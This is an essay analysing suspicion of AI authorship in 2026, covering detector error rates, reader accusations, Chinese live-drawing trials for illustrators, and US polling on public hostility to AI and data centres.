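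The charge of racism is separate from the question of whether AI wrote the book, because an accuser's fairness doesn't determine whether the accusation is true. Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, blames detection software, institutions that protected their authority at an author's expense, and a history in which people have been too quick to suspect Black intelligence of fraud. Even neutral software will catch only distrusted authors if people scan no one else's work, so it would be useful to run the same detectors on the other 15 longlisted novels and see whether anyone had overlooked a similar score.

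### How many of the accused are innocent

Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which AI wrote 100. A detector catches 90% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It therefore flags 90 manuscripts correctly and 18 wrongly, so one in six of the flagged authors is innocent.

If AI wrote only 10 of the manuscripts, the same detector catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 20 of the other 990. Now more than two-thirds of the accused are innocent, although the software is no worse. In general, if *b* is the share of manuscripts that AI wrote, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human manuscripts it wrongly flags, the innocent share of the accused is

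*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*].

A prize jury faces a similar problem on a smaller scale. Even if people wrote all 16 novels on a longlist, a detector with a 2% false alarm rate would flag at least one about 28% of the time.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. With 10 AI-written manuscripts among 1,000, two detectors that err independently would both flag about eight of the AI-written manuscripts and, on average, less than 0.5 human-written manuscripts. If both misclassify the same human prose, perhaps because their makers trained them on similar texts, their agreement adds no evidence. Claudel's remark that the detectors agreed is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing how often both are wrong about the same manuscript.

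Detection rates depend heavily on how a writer used the AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites tests on literary prose in which leading detectors flagged 97% of the text that a model wrote from an ordinary prompt, but only 3% when the model had received extra training on one author's books. A clean result is therefore poor evidence that a writer did not use AI. These figures also do not include how often detectors wrongly flag novelists' own writing, which an accused novelist most needs to know.

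*But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the best detector misclassified about 13% of images. If its error rate were the same for human and AI images, and 100 of 1,000 images were AI-made, it would correctly flag 87 of those and wrongly flag 117 human-made ones.

Most people cannot do better by eye, and they misjudged 38.7% of the images in the same test. In six experiments, 4,600 participants judging written self-descriptions were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Training raised accuracy to only about 55% in another study that Dibia cites. People who write with chatbots every day are much better at recognising AI-written non-fiction, so an experienced accuser may deserve more attention than a random one.

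A detector's average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for some writers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. Detectors have changed a great deal since then, so this figure is not a reliable guide to current ones, but the risk is easy to miss. Suppose 800 native speakers and 200 non-native speakers each submit an honest manuscript, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the first group and 6% of the second. Its overall error rate is only 2%, but 12 of the 20 writers it wrongly flags are non-native speakers.

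### What makes Amazon reviewers suspicious

Readers also accuse authors of using AI without relying on detection software. In research published in September 2026, Dibia examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. An AI model scored each review from 1 to 10 for how prominently it expressed suspicion that AI had written the book, and Dibia counted scores of 5 or more as accusations. Dibia also judged 50 of the reviews without seeing the model's scores and agreed with it on 49.

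The model counted 38 accusations, or 4.4% of the reviews. They made up 35.1% of the critical reviews of books about generative AI, and no more than 5.7% in any other category. Two of the 38 did not mention AI, including one from 2018 whose writer probably suspected a human ghostwriter. The table shows the main evidence in the other 36.

| Main reason for suspecting AI | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Prose style, such as dashes and repetitive sentences | 8 |
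| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| No reason given | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd pictures | 4 |
| An author who seems not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's earlier work | 1 |

Some of these reasons are much better than others. A gardening guide with photographs of the wrong plants and an author nobody can trace deserves suspicion. Dull prose is weak evidence of AI use, because people wrote dull books long before ChatGPT. Two of the accusations were false, since the books came out in 2018 and 2019.

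Readers also disagree about whether good or bad grammar is a sign of AI. The experienced chatbot users in a study that Dibia cites suspected AI when the grammar was flawless, whereas some Amazon reviewers suspected it when they found mistakes. One reviewer thought a computer security guide was either AI slop, badly edited, or written by someone whose first language was not English. A writer with imperfect English can therefore face suspicion either for making mistakes or for using a chatbot to remove them.

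Reviews that strongly complained of shallowness were more likely to also blame AI when the book was about AI or machine learning (13%) than when it was about history, gardening or self-help (4.4%). Readers of AI books may be quicker to suspect AI. They may also be right more often, because people who write about chatbots probably use them more. Dibia did not know which books AI had written, so the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

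Reviews that accuse a book of being AI-written tend to give low ratings, but the accusations are much less clearly linked to how the book does overall. About 68% of the accusing reviews gave one star, compared with 50% of the other critical reviews. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* drew the most accusations, in half of the 18 critical reviews examined, yet it averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews. Books with accusations ranked no lower on Amazon's bestseller lists than books without them. But all 78 books in the study were already bestsellers, so it would have missed any book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

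### Drawing live to answer an accusation

In one Chinese online community where people commission anime-style pictures of characters, an artist suspected of using AI may have to draw in front of an audience. Members call this an AI *duidu*, a bet on whether the artist used AI. In a study published in November 2026, Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 women who had taken part in one. Eleven had been accusers and five had been intermediaries, but only three had been accused, so the study reflects the accusers' side better than that of the accused.

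The accuser may be the buyer or anyone else in the community. Five of the accusers first saw the disputed pictures in their social media feeds. One published a list of suspicious details, including a braided necklace chain that stopped where it met a string of beads. Others looked for extra fingers, contradictory lighting, or a style unlike the artist's earlier work. Most people who only have doubts keep quiet, but a rude or defiant reply from the artist often leads them to issue a public challenge. Artists sometimes propose the bet themselves.

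Each side usually gives an intermediary two to three times the artist's normal price. An artist who refuses looks guilty, though one accuser pointed out that plenty of artists are socially anxious. An accuser who refuses to bet loses credibility. The earliest trials involved no money. Members added stakes to stop artists from running away and to compensate those wrongly accused.

The accuser often chooses a subject that resembles the disputed picture and reveals it only after the livestream starts, so that the artist has no time to prepare an AI image. Streams now normally last two hours, although some have lasted all night. A second camera may film the artist's hands and desk. In one case the rules limited bathroom breaks to five minutes.

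Viewers then vote, usually after proving that they are recognised artists or have spent enough on commissions. They compare the technique in the two pictures and look for odd mistakes that appear in both. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided that the artist had used AI. Accusers win most of the time, and none of the interviewees' own cases had ended in a vote for the artist. One accuser estimated that only ten or twenty artists had cleared themselves. Another participant thought this was because people seldom challenge artists whose work shows no problems.

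Artists who lose a trial may have to pay or apologise, but the damage to their reputation usually matters more. Members blacklist them, warn buyers, and report them in large numbers until platforms remove their certification. Some of these artists open a new account and carry on. One accused artist, whose trial never took place, reported her harassers to the police, who opened a case. Shen and colleagues found few ways to restore the reputation of someone falsely accused.

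Drawing live can show that an artist has the skill to make a work, but not whether she used AI to make an earlier one. Suppose 100 artists go through a live-drawing trial, and 60 of them used AI. Twenty of the 60 draw well enough to pass, and 10 of the 40 who did not use AI fail because hundreds of strangers are watching. Fifty artists then pass, including 20 who used AI, and 50 fail, including 10 who did not. The real numbers are unknown, but the interviewees recognised both kinds of mistake. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked her. Most interviewees still thought the trials worthwhile, mainly because they deter artists from secretly using AI.

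### Fair exchange or group membership

One explanation for this policing is that it protects a fair exchange. Buyers pay extra for an artist's time and skill, and an artist who secretly uses AI takes the money without supplying them. The ArtStation protesters defended a similar moral economy. If this explanation is right, people will object to deception more than to AI, cheated buyers will want their money back, and an artist who openly sells cheap AI pictures will be left alone.

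The other explanation is that people reject AI partly to show who belongs. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that taste marks a person's social position. People set themselves apart by appreciating the right things and being seen to dislike the wrong ones. On this account, spotting an AI picture shows expertise and condemning it shows loyalty. If so, we would expect outsiders to fare badly, public verdicts to matter more than refunds, and honest disclosure not to protect an artist.

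Shen and colleagues' commission study supports the exchange account of why the community has the rule, since it found that members mainly worried about artists misrepresenting the time and effort behind a picture. More is at stake when a commission costs more, and some artists who lost their disputes gave buyers partial refunds. One accused artist sympathised with buyers who love a picture, post it online, and then learn from strangers that it is probably AI.

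Group membership better explains how the trials work. The community expects artists to oppose AI publicly, not just to be honest about it. Only people with recognised experience can vote, and they often qualify through a platform certification that one participant compared to a civil-service exam. One artist who did not know the community's customs learned only after losing that drawing the picture by hand was not enough to win. One intermediary said that "the money is not the point, the point is that everyone knows."

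Some of this evidence fits both explanations, that members are defending honest trade and that they are defending the group's boundary. Strangers who expose a cheat may be showing off, but they also protect the next buyer, and experienced voters may be better judges. The clearest test would be how members treat an artist who labels her pictures as AI-assisted and charges half the usual price. If they drove her out instead of ignoring her, they would be defending the group's boundary rather than honest trade. The study describes no such case, though the pressure to oppose AI in public suggests that she would not be welcome.

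### Certificates, drafts and recordings

People who want to avoid an accusation can collect evidence while they work. The table compares their main options with a live trial.

| Evidence | What it can show | Cost to an honest maker | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made certificate | The maker made a promise or passed a review | A form, a fee or some samples | Lie, or start using AI after passing |
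| Saved drafts | The work developed in stages | Keeping every version and showing it to others | Have AI produce rough early versions |
| Process recording | Somebody appeared to make the work step by step | Hours of filming and some privacy | Generate the recording, or copy an AI image off camera |
| Live trial | The maker has the necessary skill | Hours of public scrutiny | Use a stand-in or a hidden reference picture |

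A certificate that requires only a signature is weak evidence of human authorship, because a dishonest author can sign as easily as an honest one. It becomes informative only if liars have a serious chance of being caught and something to lose. Reviewing the work before certifying it should help, but the Chinese commission platform Mihuashi checks only the finished picture and a few images of the process. Participants in Shen and colleagues' study found suspicious pictures even among its certified artists.

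Drafts are more useful because they can be checked against one another. One participant became suspicious of a layered picture file in which a highly finished detail had nothing painted underneath. Drafts can also be evidence against their owner, as the files of *C'était ça ou mourir* were. Missing drafts prove much less, because many honest writers work in a single document and overwrite it every day. The public could conclude little from Orélien's failure to produce his promised file until Boréal examined the versions it had.

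Before the live trials, suspected artists often published videos of their process, but these became less convincing as members came to believe that AI could fake them too. A poor recording can also add to suspicion. One artist's video began with clean outlines and no sketch, which viewers took as further evidence of guilt. The surprise subject in a live trial is harder to prepare for, but it has loopholes too. In one case, the person negotiating on behalf of an account turned out to be speaking for another artist, who lived near an art academy.

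Producing this evidence also takes time away from creative work. An illustrator who spends 20 hours on a picture and another 2 hours recording, storing and explaining the process in effect earns 9% less per hour. She may also avoid new styles, because a sudden change can attract suspicion.

Buyers and artists could prevent some disputes by agreeing on the evidence before work begins. Members of the commission community disagreed about whether an artist may use AI to find ideas or pose references, so an artist could break a rule without knowing it existed. A contract could list the permitted uses of AI and require the artist to provide a sketch, a half-finished version and the layered file. A determined cheat could still fake these, but an honest artist would know what to keep and would not have to prove her innocence to several hundred strangers after finishing the picture.

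## Hostility becomes general and political, 2026

In 2026 about half of American adults were more worried than pleased about AI in general, and several cities, states and countries halted construction of data centres, which house the computers that run it. This hostility may have little to do with AI-made work, because these people were not judging a particular picture or song.

### What the best surveys found

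In June 2026, 52% of American adults said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 9% said they were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. These figures come from a survey of 3,488 people, conducted from 22 to 28 June and reported in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. When Pew first asked, in November 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% more excited.

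In an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post from 9 to 13 October, 57% of 2,545 adults called AI a bad thing for society. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that strong enthusiasm was very rare. In the poll, 2% chose "extremely good" and 17% chose "extremely bad".

Pew surveyed another 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people worried that AI was moving too fast than before. The shares who expected it to harm the environment and schools had also risen sharply, mainly because of young adults.

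Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up for. Americans were more negative than positive about AI in all five, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. The table shows two of these surveys and two questions from a separate NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) and The Washington Times (2026) reported the NBC News results.

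| Survey | Question | Negative | Positive | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good? | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| NBC News, March | Positive or negative view of AI? | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| NBC News, March | Do the benefits outweigh the costs? | 57% | 34% | 9% |

More Americans dislike AI than like it, but Pew's ratio of nearly six critics to one enthusiast exaggerates the difference. The ratio is less than two to one in the other three rows. Pew lets people answer "equally concerned and excited", which suits somebody who likes AI but sees its risks. Quinnipiac University, which telephoned 1,397 people and asked them to choose between harm and good, got nearly four times Pew's share of positive answers but only a slightly larger share of negative ones. So many of the people in Pew's middle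 group probably lean towards AI, although the two questions differ in other ways too.

NBC asked the same voters both poll questions, so the 11-point difference in negative answers cannot come from a different sample. Some people evidently have no strong feelings about AI but still think its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

### Young adults catch up with their elders

Pew's overall figure for concern was the same in 2023 and 2026, but the figures for some age groups changed a great deal. The table shows the percentage of each group who were more concerned than excited.

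| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 52% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, so the two changes largely cancelled out. In 2023, adults under 30 were much less likely to be worried than those of retirement age, but by 2026 the difference had almost disappeared.

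Other polls showed a clearer turn against AI in 2026. Gallup found that attitudes cooled after improving for two years, most among young adults. In Quinnipiac's poll, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in less than a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

### Using AI and disapproving of it

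People were using AI more during the same period. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, 49% said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Pew had changed the wording of the question, so part of the rise may not be real, but the share who used ChatGPT had also risen every year since 2023.

These totals do not show that anyone dislikes what they use. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 52% are mainly concerned about AI, as few as 1% could be in both groups. But *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots. If that was still true in June, when 55% of them were mainly concerned about AI, at least 21% of adults under 30 were both chatbot users and mainly concerned.

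Pew also asked chatbot users how the tools affected them. Of all adults under 30, 25% said chatbots helped their creativity and 20% said chatbots hurt it. Only 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, so about three in ten young users thought the tools hurt their creativity.

It can be rational to use a tool and wish it did not exist. Suppose 100 graduates are competing for 10 jobs, and each sends 20 applications. One of them uses a chatbot to send 60, which improves her chances. When the other 99 do the same, the average chance is again one in ten, and employers have three times as many applications to read. If she alone gave up the chatbot, she would be worse off, but if everyone did, she would have the same chance of a job and less work to do. In February, Pew's respondents were also more likely to think AI would have a negative effect on society (40%) than on them personally (31%).

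Few people who avoid chatbots seem to do so for fear of being judged. In *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% gave privacy, 45% gave inaccuracy and only 3% gave fear of being judged. But Pew offered only five reasons, and none was that using AI is wrong. Someone who avoids chatbots to support illustrators would have had to choose "not interested" or no reason.

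### Booing at graduation

In May 2026, students at American graduation ceremonies booed speakers who talked about AI. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, write that students booed "any mention" of it, whereas Rogelberg's article described them booing speakers who celebrated it. If students booed only praise, they were disagreeing with the speakers and might have applauded one who shared their worries, but if they booed every mention, they may simply have been sick of the subject.

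Many of the graduates who booed must have used AI themselves, since most college students use it for coursework. The volume of the booing is also a poor guide to how many students objected. If 500 of 5,000 graduates boo, the speaker hears them but can't tell what the other 4,500 think.

Polls of people their age suggest that jobs were a large part of the grievance. In 2024, 61% of adults under 30 told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. By June 2026, the share had risen to 73%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Generation Z, the generation now leaving college, was the most pessimistic about work. People about to look for a first job have good reason to resent being told to welcome technology that might take it, whether or not they object to AI-made pictures.

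### How much of the hostility is about AI-made work

Jobs are also the most common worry among adults of all ages. In June, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% two years earlier, and only 5% expected it to add any. In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Seventy-one percent also expected it to make their personal information less secure. In a September Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

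Of the public's worries about AI, its effect on creativity is the most closely related to art and writing. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues reported in 2025 that 53% of Americans expected AI to make people worse at creative thinking, while 16% expected an improvement. Far more also expected AI to harm relationships than to help them. However, these questions were about AI's effect on people's abilities, and someone who expects it to weaken creativity may still enjoy an AI-made song.

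Only a few questions in general polls concern authorship directly. For *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025), Pew asked people how they would feel if they learned that AI had been involved in seven things, including a speech, a song, a painting and a news article. Reactions leaned negative for all seven, but many people expressed no opinion either way. Most people also want to be able to tell whether a person or AI made something, though they may not care much about the answer.

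The timing suggests that AI-made work was not the original cause of the hostility. In 2021, before the public could use ChatGPT or the image generators, 37% of Americans were already mainly concerned about AI. By 2026 the figure had risen 15 points, to 52%. Bad pictures and fake bands may have contributed to that rise, along with other events of those years. They may also have given people who were already worried a new reason to worry, which Pew's question would not measure.

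Luccioni and LaCroix mention that the first feature film made entirely with AI to reach cinemas, a Chinese production, failed at the box office in October 2026 despite high expectations. This is weak evidence of what the public thinks of AI-made art, because most people who skip a film haven't considered how it was made, and many films with human actors also fail.

A better survey would ask people who dislike AI to give their main reason in their own words before showing them any list. If one in twenty mentioned art, writing or authorship, the artists' protests would be largely separate from the public's general dislike of AI. If one in three did, AI-made work would be a much larger part of the public's complaint than present polls suggest. The survey should also ask where people last came across AI, because even those who seldom think about art might have formed their opinion of it from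 the slop in their feeds.

### Parties and data centres

Concern about AI is common in both parties. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and about one in ten in either party was more excited than concerned. Some groups still view AI favourably when the question has no middle answer. In an April Fox News poll of 1,001 voters, 53% of Republicans and 54% of people in households with incomes of $100,000 or more viewed AI favourably, while 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents viewed it unfavourably. People with higher incomes may expect to gain more from AI or to lose less, but the poll does not show which.

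Neither party had clearly won voters' trust on AI. When Fox News asked which would handle it better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten adults want the government to give priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. But in Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. If these figures are right, at least 47% of Americans hold both views.

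Data centres gave this discontent a local target. Someone who fears for her job cannot easily vote against AI, but she can attend a council meeting about a data centre near her home. Luccioni and LaCroix describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 midterm elections. San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted data centre construction.

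Many of the complaints are about electricity, water and pollution. A local grid can take years to add enough capacity for a large data centre, so some operators install gas-burning generators on site. Elon Musk's company xAI did this early on with its Colossus 1 centre, and the resulting pollution led to protests and a lawsuit. A neighbour could reasonably object to such generators whatever the data centre was used for.

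People have also protested in India, Britain and France. In Amsterdam, activists threw balloons filled with acid at a data centre under construction, and others vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. These events show that some people outside the United States are angry. They don't show whether most people in those countries agree, because a country can have a determined protest movement even if its public is mostly pleased with AI.

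### Cohen's model of a moral panic

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the public reaction to AI sometimes resembles a moral panic, in which public alarm about a supposed threat to shared values is out of proportion to the harm the threat does. The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the idea in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the mods and rockers, two British youth groups whose scuffles at seaside resorts had drawn alarmed newspaper coverage.

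In Luccioni and LaCroix's summary of the model, a panic starts with a fairly minor incident, which the press exaggerates. Politicians and other public figures, whom sociologists call moral entrepreneurs, then condemn those involved as a threat to society's values. Experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and the authorities respond with punishments, surveillance or new laws, which often outlast the panic. The people blamed become "folk devils", usually members of a group with little power, and the public pays less attention to the real source of its anxiety.

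Luccioni and LaCroix think AI departs from this pattern in two ways. The first is that many of the loudest alarms come from the heads of AI companies, whereas one would not expect mods to lead a campaign against themselves. They see a commercial motive, because a company that calls its product powerful enough to end civilisation is also telling investors that it is very powerful. Strict licensing rules could then suit the largest companies, which can afford to comply when smaller rivals cannot. The second difference is that the folk devil is an imagined machine with a will of its own rather than a group of people.

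The word "AI" covers chatbots, programs that read medical scans, surveillance cameras and machines that do not exist yet. Protesters' placards have shown killer robots alongside figures for chatbots' water use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that attacking all of these as one thing makes AI sound like a single, independent agent, which is how AI companies like to present it. They say this draws attention away from the people who decided to burn gas for electricity or copy books for training.

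They give an example from climate policy. The programs most useful for modelling the climate and monitoring wildlife are mostly small and do not generate text or pictures. The large language models behind the building boom use far more energy and have done little for the climate so far. An executive who says that "AI" will help to solve climate change can therefore use the achievements of the small programs to justify power stations for the large language models.

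The same confusion can mislead opponents. People who want both cleaner air and payment for artists can sensibly march together, but they need different laws for each. A ban on new data centres in New York would not help an illustrator whose pictures are already in a training set, and paying her would not reduce air pollution beside a gas turbine.

### Whether the alarm is out of proportion

The term "moral panic" implies that the alarm is greater than the harm, and Luccioni and LaCroix do not show this for most of what people fear. They call the underlying anxieties "genuine and justified", and their evidence includes more than 100,000 American job cuts in 2026 for which employers cited AI, as well as pollution, lost work for artists and false accusations against writers. Some employers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but a worker who reads such announcements and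 expects fewer jobs is not panicking. The fear of extinction is harder to judge because extinction has not happened.

Public concern has also lasted longer than a panic usually does. Pew's figure rose to 52% by 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since.

People do not always treat AI as one thing. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found that Americans were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding on insurance claims. Twice as many were uncomfortable as comfortable with its use in diagnosis and treatment. Pollsters create confusion when they ask for one opinion of "AI", because one person may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a killer robot.

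A commercial motive can't explain all the warnings either. Luccioni and LaCroix mention open letters, some signed by thousands of researchers and policymakers, that called for a pause or an end to AI development. Most of the signatories presumably had no AI product to sell. Neither did the people who told Quinnipiac that they feared for human survival, although some may have picked up the fear from executives who did.

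A warning can be true even when it benefits the person who gives it, as when a locksmith warns about burglars. One headline that Luccioni and LaCroix cite as alarmism reported a warning about "existential risks" in an Anthropic filing. Companies have to describe serious risks to investors in such filings, and investors can sue companies that leave them out, so this is a poor example of advertising. Fear has also cost the industry money if it helped persuade San Francisco and New York to stop the building of data centres.

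Cohen's original model may fit the hunt for secret AI users better than it fits the opposition to data centres, because the folk devils in the hunt are people. Strangers published Coral Hart's private details, and crowds have watched accused illustrators draw for hours. Luccioni and LaCroix note that accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors. Some of the accused, however, had deceived their readers or clients.

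Researchers could test for panic by asking people how much harm they think AI does, such as how much water a chatbot uses, and then telling them the best available estimate. If their guesses were far too high and their opposition faded once they learned the estimate, their alarm would have been out of proportion. If they had guessed about right, or still objected after learning the estimate, "panic" would be the wrong word for at least that part of the hostility.

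### "Human" as the word of 2026

Cambridge Dictionary chose "human" as its word of 2026, a year after Merriam-Webster chose "slop". The choices are some evidence that the difference between people and machines had become a common subject, but they don't show how many people were hostile to AI, or why. They also don't show that the public first named what it disliked and then what it wanted instead, because the editors of two different dictionaries were each looking for a word to sum up a year.

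Both sides also use the word "human". An illustrator may advertise her work as human-made, a patient may want a human to check the diagnosis, and an AI company may boast of human-level performance. Comparing how often "human-made" appeared in shop listings and on book covers in 2021 and in 2026 would be a better test of whether sellers had come to think customers would pay for human-made work.
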